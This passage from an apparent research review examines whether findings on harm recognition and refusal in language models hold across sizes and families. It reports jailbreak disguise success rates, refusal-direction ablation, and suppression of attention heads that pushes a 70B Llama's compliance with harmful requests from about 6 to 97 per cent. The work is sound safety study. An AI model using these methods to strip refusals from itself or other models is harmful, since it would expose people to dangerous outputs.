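In arithmetic and factual recall, the weaker performance reflects a missing ability. A model that cannot state a fact needs more exposure to it, and one that misses a wrong sum needs the correct result to be available in time for its check. The models in Ding and colleagues' test could already label harmful requests, refuse them and answer them, so their compliance needs a different explanation.

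If a model used separate weights to detect harmful requests and to generate harmful text, it could recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, because it could produce the text without the components that help it label the request correctly. This separation would not explain whether the model answers or refuses, which depends on how recognition affects refusal and on whatever else in the prompt favours compliance.

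The remedies differ for the same reason. Supplying a missing result to an earlier layer repaired arithmetic validation, but Yong and Bach found that models do not always refuse a request, even after writing that it is harmful.

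## How far the findings hold across model sizes and families

A result from an eight-billion-parameter model could hold in other models in four senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The other models might also judge a request harmful and still answer it. They might represent harm and refusal with the same geometry, meaning similar angles between directions at similar depths. They might rely on the same kinds of components, such as early attention heads and late MLPs. Or the same intervention might change their responses in the same way.

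The most detailed studies cover a narrow range of sizes. Ding and colleagues measured the behavioural gap in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they compared hidden states and word importance in only three models, with seven to nine billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues' evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate comes from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the separation may not hold in larger ones. The table lists the main tests that cover more sizes or families.

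| What might generalise | Study | Sizes | Families | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural gap | Ding and colleagues | 7B–72B | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Same requests in both modes | Gap in all five models |
| Geometry | Chua and colleagues | 7B–14B, 70B | Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi, Gemma | Angles between harm and refusal directions | Partly the same |
| Geometry | Frank, censorship study | 4B–9B | Models from four labs | Angle between political and safety directions | Very different in one lab |
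| Components | Weng and colleagues | 1B–27B | Qwen, Llama, Gemma | Recognition and refusal writing by module | Same division in all 18 pairs |
| Components | *Robust Harmful Features* | 7B, 8B, 70B | Llama | Classifying attention heads | Both head types in all three |
| Components | Frank, routing study | 2B–72B | Models from six labs | Full analysis of three, screening of nine | Gates in three, candidates in nine |
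| Intervention | Arditi and colleagues | 1.8B–72B | 13 chat models | Ablating a refusal direction | Fewer refusals in all 13 |
| Intervention | Chua and colleagues | 7B–72B | Llama, Qwen | Training with HARC | Less harm at every size |
| Intervention | Reblitz-Richardson | 7B–20B | OLMo, Llama, Qwen, GPT-OSS | What refusal draws on | Differs by family |

### Size and behaviour

Larger models do not consistently resist disguised requests better or worse than smaller ones. Chua and colleagues tested four other disguises and found the same split between families as Ding and colleagues. On a harm score from 0 to 100, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 18.8 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter one, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 10.9 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter one.

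Chua and colleagues write that larger models comply more often because they understand disguised prompts better. Their averages support this only for Llama. CodeAttack fits the explanation in both families, scoring 33.8 points higher in the larger Llama and 21.5 points higher in the larger Qwen. But DeepInception scored lower in the larger model of each family, so the effect of size depends on the disguise. The models were not asked to judge the requests in this test, so the figures measure only their answers, not whether they detected the harm.

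The choice of test requests can matter more than model size. *Robust Harmful Features* kept only cases in which a model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. From about 10,000 candidates, it obtained 378 cases for Llama-2-7B, 176 for Llama-3-8B and 40 for Llama-3-70B. It attributes the decline to the larger model's stronger safety training. Yet Llama-3.1-70B, a later version, gave unsafe answers to 65 per cent of the ReNeLLM requests in Ding and colleagues' test. A success rate below half a per cent on one set of disguises is therefore a poor guide to how a 70-billion-parameter Llama will respond to another.

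The same paper also tested whether internal signals identify harm better than refusals do. It compared a detector built from the outputs of attention heads with each model's refusals on ten collections of prompts. The measure was macro-F1, which accounts for both missed harm and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Model | Score from refusals | Score from internal signals |
|---|---|---|
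| Gemma-2-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |

The internal signals identified toxic messages better than refusals did in all seven models, though the difference was smallest in the two Llamas. Detection did not improve with size in either Gemma or Qwen. Part of the difference is not a safety failure, because some collections contain toxic messages that a model can reasonably respond to. The researchers also tuned the detector's threshold for each model, which gave it an advantage over the refusals.

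### Comparing layers at the same relative depth

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, so layer 27 is near the end of the smaller model but about a third of the way through the larger. Researchers therefore compare layers by fractional depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 24 of 32 and layer 60 of 80 both have a fractional depth of 0.75.

Chua and colleagues used fractional depth to check whether the larger Llama has the same geometry. They gave each layer a score based on four directions, namely harm and refusal in the prompt (H_p and R_p) and in the response (H_r and R_r):

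score = (1 − |cos(H_p, R_p)|) × (1 − |cos(H_r, R_r)|) × |cos(H_p, H_r)| × |cos(R_p, R_r)|

The score is high when harm and refusal point in different directions but each keeps roughly the same direction from prompt to response. If the four cosines are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.19.

The curves for the two Llama models overlap when plotted against fractional depth, so the larger model may go through a similar sequence of stages spread over more layers. But the score is a product, so different geometries can produce the same value. In the example, swapping the first two cosines would leave the score unchanged, even though harm and refusal would be closer together in the prompt and further apart in the response. The published curves also compare only this pair of models.

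Chua and colleagues used the score to choose which layers to train. They chose layers at similar relative depths in two models, 25 to 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. However, their method excludes the final layers, and in both models the chosen layers were the last four it allowed. The similar depths may therefore come from that limit and not from a shared structure.

Fractional depth is also a less reliable guide to the best layer in some families than in others. In his censorship study, Frank compared probe accuracy in detecting political content at each model's best layer with the average accuracy over a fixed band, from 40 to 75 per cent of the model's depth. The two were within six percentage points of each other in six of eight models. The exceptions were GLM-4-9B, where accuracy was 94.8 per cent at the best layer and 78.8 per cent over the band, and Phi-4-mini,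 where it was 99.0 and 83.3 per cent. Phi's best layer was the 30th of 32, so a study that examined only the middle layers would have underestimated how well a probe can detect political content in that model.

### Harm and refusal directions in five families

Chua and colleagues extended their analysis of directions from Llama and Qwen to Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. They report that in all five families, harm and refusal have separate directions during the response, and each direction is positively aligned with its counterpart in the prompt. The separation within the prompt varied more, and was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen. Separation within the prompt matters most for Zhao and colleagues' account, in which a model detects harm before it responds but does not refuse.

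The figures for Qwen are hard to reconcile. Elsewhere in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B's harm and refusal directions in the prompt have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.17 through most of the network, which would make them well separated, while its response directions have a similarity of 0.69 at layer 27. This is the reverse of the pattern in the comparison of five families. That comparison used an earlier layer for Qwen, but Chua and colleagues describe the structure there as similar. The separation of Qwen's response directions is therefore less certain than the summary of all five families implies.

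Even models that separate harm from refusal can do so at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompt directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, their similarity doesn't peak in the middle layers and rises sharply only at the end. An intervention at a middle layer might therefore change both harm and refusal in Llama but mainly one of them in Qwen.

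The overlap between political content and harmfulness also varies across models. Frank compared each model's political direction with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The cosine similarity was about 0.05 in models from three labs but reached 0.93 in the early layers of a model from a fourth. That model may have learned to treat political topics as a safety matter, or its early layers may respond to something the political and harmful prompts share, such as loaded vocabulary.

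### Why directions from two models are hard to compare

Frank also reports that directions extracted from one model are meaningless when applied to another. He takes this as evidence that each lab's training produces its own routing from detection to response. But the evidence is weak, because there is no reason to expect the coordinates of two separately trained models to match, even if their routing is the same.

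Suppose model A represents harm along (1, 0) and refusal along (0, 1). Model B performs the same computation, but training happened to put harm along (0, 1) and refusal along (1, 0). The cosine between the two models' harm directions is therefore 0, and adding A's harm direction to B would increase refusal while leaving B's representation of harm unchanged.

The same applies to any rotation Q of the whole space. Rotating every direction in a model preserves the angles within it,

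cos(Qa, Qb) = cos(a, b)

but the angle between a and Qa can take almost any value. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in either direction. We would therefore expect a value near zero between two unaligned models whether or not they had learned the same mechanism.

Angles measured within each model avoid this problem, so Frank's contrast between 0.05 and 0.93 is better evidence of a difference between labs than the failed transfer. A fairer test of transfer would first align the two spaces. Researchers could give both models the same neutral texts, fit a matrix M that converts A's hidden states into B's, and steer B with M times A's harm direction. If that also failed, but directions for unrelated properties transferred, the models would probably represent harm differently.

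### Attention, MLPs and the two head types

Weng and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about components, from 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Post-training increased the net contribution of MLPs to refusal in all 18 pairs but increased that of attention in only 12, so the finding about MLPs is more consistent.

If increases and decreases were equally likely, the probability of seeing increases in all 18 pairs would be 1 in 262,144. This figure overstates the evidence because related models share training data and methods. The pairs come from six model families within the Qwen, Llama and Gemma lines. If we count each family as one observation, the probability is 1 in 64. This is still reasonable evidence of a general pattern in these three lines, but testing a model from another developer would add more evidence than testing another Qwen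 model.

The pattern also appears in models that reason before answering. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts during the reasoning, though less well than at its boundaries. MLPs contributed little to refusal at the points Weng and colleagues sampled within the reasoning. Their median contribution rose to 16.8 at the start of the answer, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was off. This timing is partly due to the measure, because a model is unlikely to favour the opening words of a refusal in the middle of its reasoning, even if it is already set to refuse.

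*Robust Harmful Features* found both of its attention head types in Llama-3-70B. Of the 1,728 heads in the first 27 layers, 62 were ACHs, which become less active when a harmful request is disguised, and 83 were SAHs, which become more active when the disguise succeeds. Llama-3-8B had 21 ACHs and 17 SAHs. In both models, the ACHs were earlier in the network than the SAHs, and the text of the disguises affected the two types in opposite directions.

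The researchers call this analysis preliminary because the classification depends on the 40 successful disguised requests. They suggest that the larger number of SAHs may mean bigger models represent safety more robustly. That goes beyond the evidence, since a different set of 40 requests might change the counts, and SAHs may respond to disguises rather than harm. Small samples have misled model comparisons before. When Frank screened 46 models for political bias with eight prompts per condition, the effect seemed widespread, but with 32 prompts it was concentrated in a few Chinese models.

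### Routing heads in larger models

Frank found a gate head using all four methods in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. Swapping the gate's output changed more of the measured difference between paired prompts in the two smaller models than in Qwen. Removing the gate weakened three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma. Encoded text weakened the detection signal by 66 per cent in Qwen, 70 per cent in Gemma and more than that in Phi.

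For nine more models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, Frank only screened for candidate heads. He did not test whether removing them affected later heads. Swapping the selected head removed between 1.0 and 4.7 per cent of the difference between paired prompts. He compared four pairs of models in which both members belong to the same generation:

| Pair | Largest effect of changing one head (nats per token) | Relative depth of selected head | Effect of swapping selected head |
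|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 50% → 90% | 8.4% → 1.9% |
| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 33% → 79% | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 47% → 88% | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 89% → 99% | 2.4% → 1.3% |

In all four pairs, the largest effect of changing a single head was smaller in the larger model, and the selected head was relatively deeper. This may mean that larger models spread routing over more heads, but the effect is a raw change in log-probability, so it also shrinks if the paired prompts differ less to begin with. The swap effect, which is a share of that difference, rose with model size in Qwen3. The largest single-head effect was also greater in the larger model in a comparison outside the four pairs, at 0.382 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.039 in Llama-3.2-3B, though these models belong to different generations.

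A more serious doubt is whether the screen finds the same kind of head in every model. A gate acts through later heads, but the heads selected in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B are in the last layer, so no later heads follow them. The screen has probably found heads that contribute to the output in some models and heads that act earlier in others. The selected heads may therefore be deeper in larger models because the search picks out a different kind of head, not because the gate moves. Frank acknowledges that the screens do not establish that the heads correspond across models.

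The mechanism may also change between generations of the same model family. In a small test with 24 prompts, refusals of political questions rose from 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B to 33 per cent in Qwen3-8B, then fell to zero in two Qwen3.5 models. The leading head's contribution to refusal was also largest in Qwen3-8B. A circuit that Frank mapped in one generation of Qwen may therefore have a smaller role, or none, in the next.

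### Whether interventions have the same effect

Researchers have repeated the ablation of a refusal direction more widely than any other intervention, and it had an effect in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Each model needed its own direction, so the result shows that the method works across models but doesn't show that a direction found in one model would work in another.

Steering ACHs against refusal also worked in Llama-3-70B. In *Robust Harmful Features*, the unmodified model answered about 6 per cent of 50 harmful requests. The rate rose to about 76 per cent with 20 heads suppressed and 97 per cent with 40. Suppressing eight heads raised it only to about 7 per cent, although eight had been enough to reach 95 per cent in Llama-3-8B.

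Refusal appears to involve 8 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3-8B and 40 of the 5,120 in Llama-3-70B. It is therefore spread over more heads in the larger model, but over the same share of them, about 0.8 per cent. The published results for the larger model include no comparison with random heads. That control matters more for the larger model because changing 40 heads is a larger disturbance than changing eight.

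HARC, the training method that raises harm and refusal scores together, also reduced harmful answers in the largest models. The table shows each model's average harm score across four disguises and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused.

| Model | Harm score before | After HARC | Harmless prompts refused before | After HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 9.2 | 10.9% | 3.5% |
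| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.8 | 6.4 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2 | 13.3 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3 | 14.8 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

The safety gain carried over to the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but the reduction in needless refusals did not. Both models refused more harmless prompts after training, and on a second test, CoCoNot, the rate for Qwen2.5-72B rose from 2.7 to 14.8 per cent. Chua and colleagues describe these rates as close to the original ones. They did not report results for ordinary refusal training at this size. Ordinary training had achieved most of the reduction in harm in the smaller models, so the results for the larger ones do not show that the harm and refusal directions caused the safety gain.

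The model families differ most clearly in what refusal depends on. In Reblitz-Richardson's interchange test, refusal appeared to depend on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3-7B but on broad moral content in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to use more than a single harm direction, but the sample was too small to tell how much more. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, refusal seemed to depend on harm, though the model's written reasoning could change whether it refused. The main causal test used only OLMo, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the other models as a check on consistency.

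The angles between directions did not predict these differences. Just before the response, the cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.08 in Llama, 0.10 in OLMo and 0.32 in Qwen. Llama had the lowest cosine, yet in the interchange test refusal and judgement shared more in Llama than in OLMo. Two quantities can depend on the same earlier information and still have directions at right angles just before the response. The interchange test therefore needs to be repeated in each new model, even if the angles are similar.

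### Commercial models

These methods require access to a model's internal states, and training with HARC also requires access to its parameters. Chua and colleagues say that closed models remain untested for this reason. Frank writes that it is unknown how routing behaves beyond 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers can measure how often a commercial model labels a request harmful and how often it answers, but they cannot tell from the responses alone whether a model that failed to refuse had recognized the harm only weakly or had a signal of harm that did not lead to refusal.

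Commercial systems also add software around the model, such as the instructions and filters in Bugaud's tests through GitHub. If a filter blocks a request, the refusal may have nothing to do with the model's hidden states. A low rate of harmful answers could therefore come from better recognition of harmful requests, a stronger link between recognition and refusal, or a safeguard outside the model.

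Developers can inspect their own models, so they could test these possibilities directly. They could turn off the outside filters, give the model harmful and harmless requests in the same disguises, and record its hidden states in both modes. Using a probe would add little computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. Interventions would take more work, since the results from Llama-3-70B suggest that changing a few attention heads may have almost no effect in a larger model, even when a similar mechanism is present.
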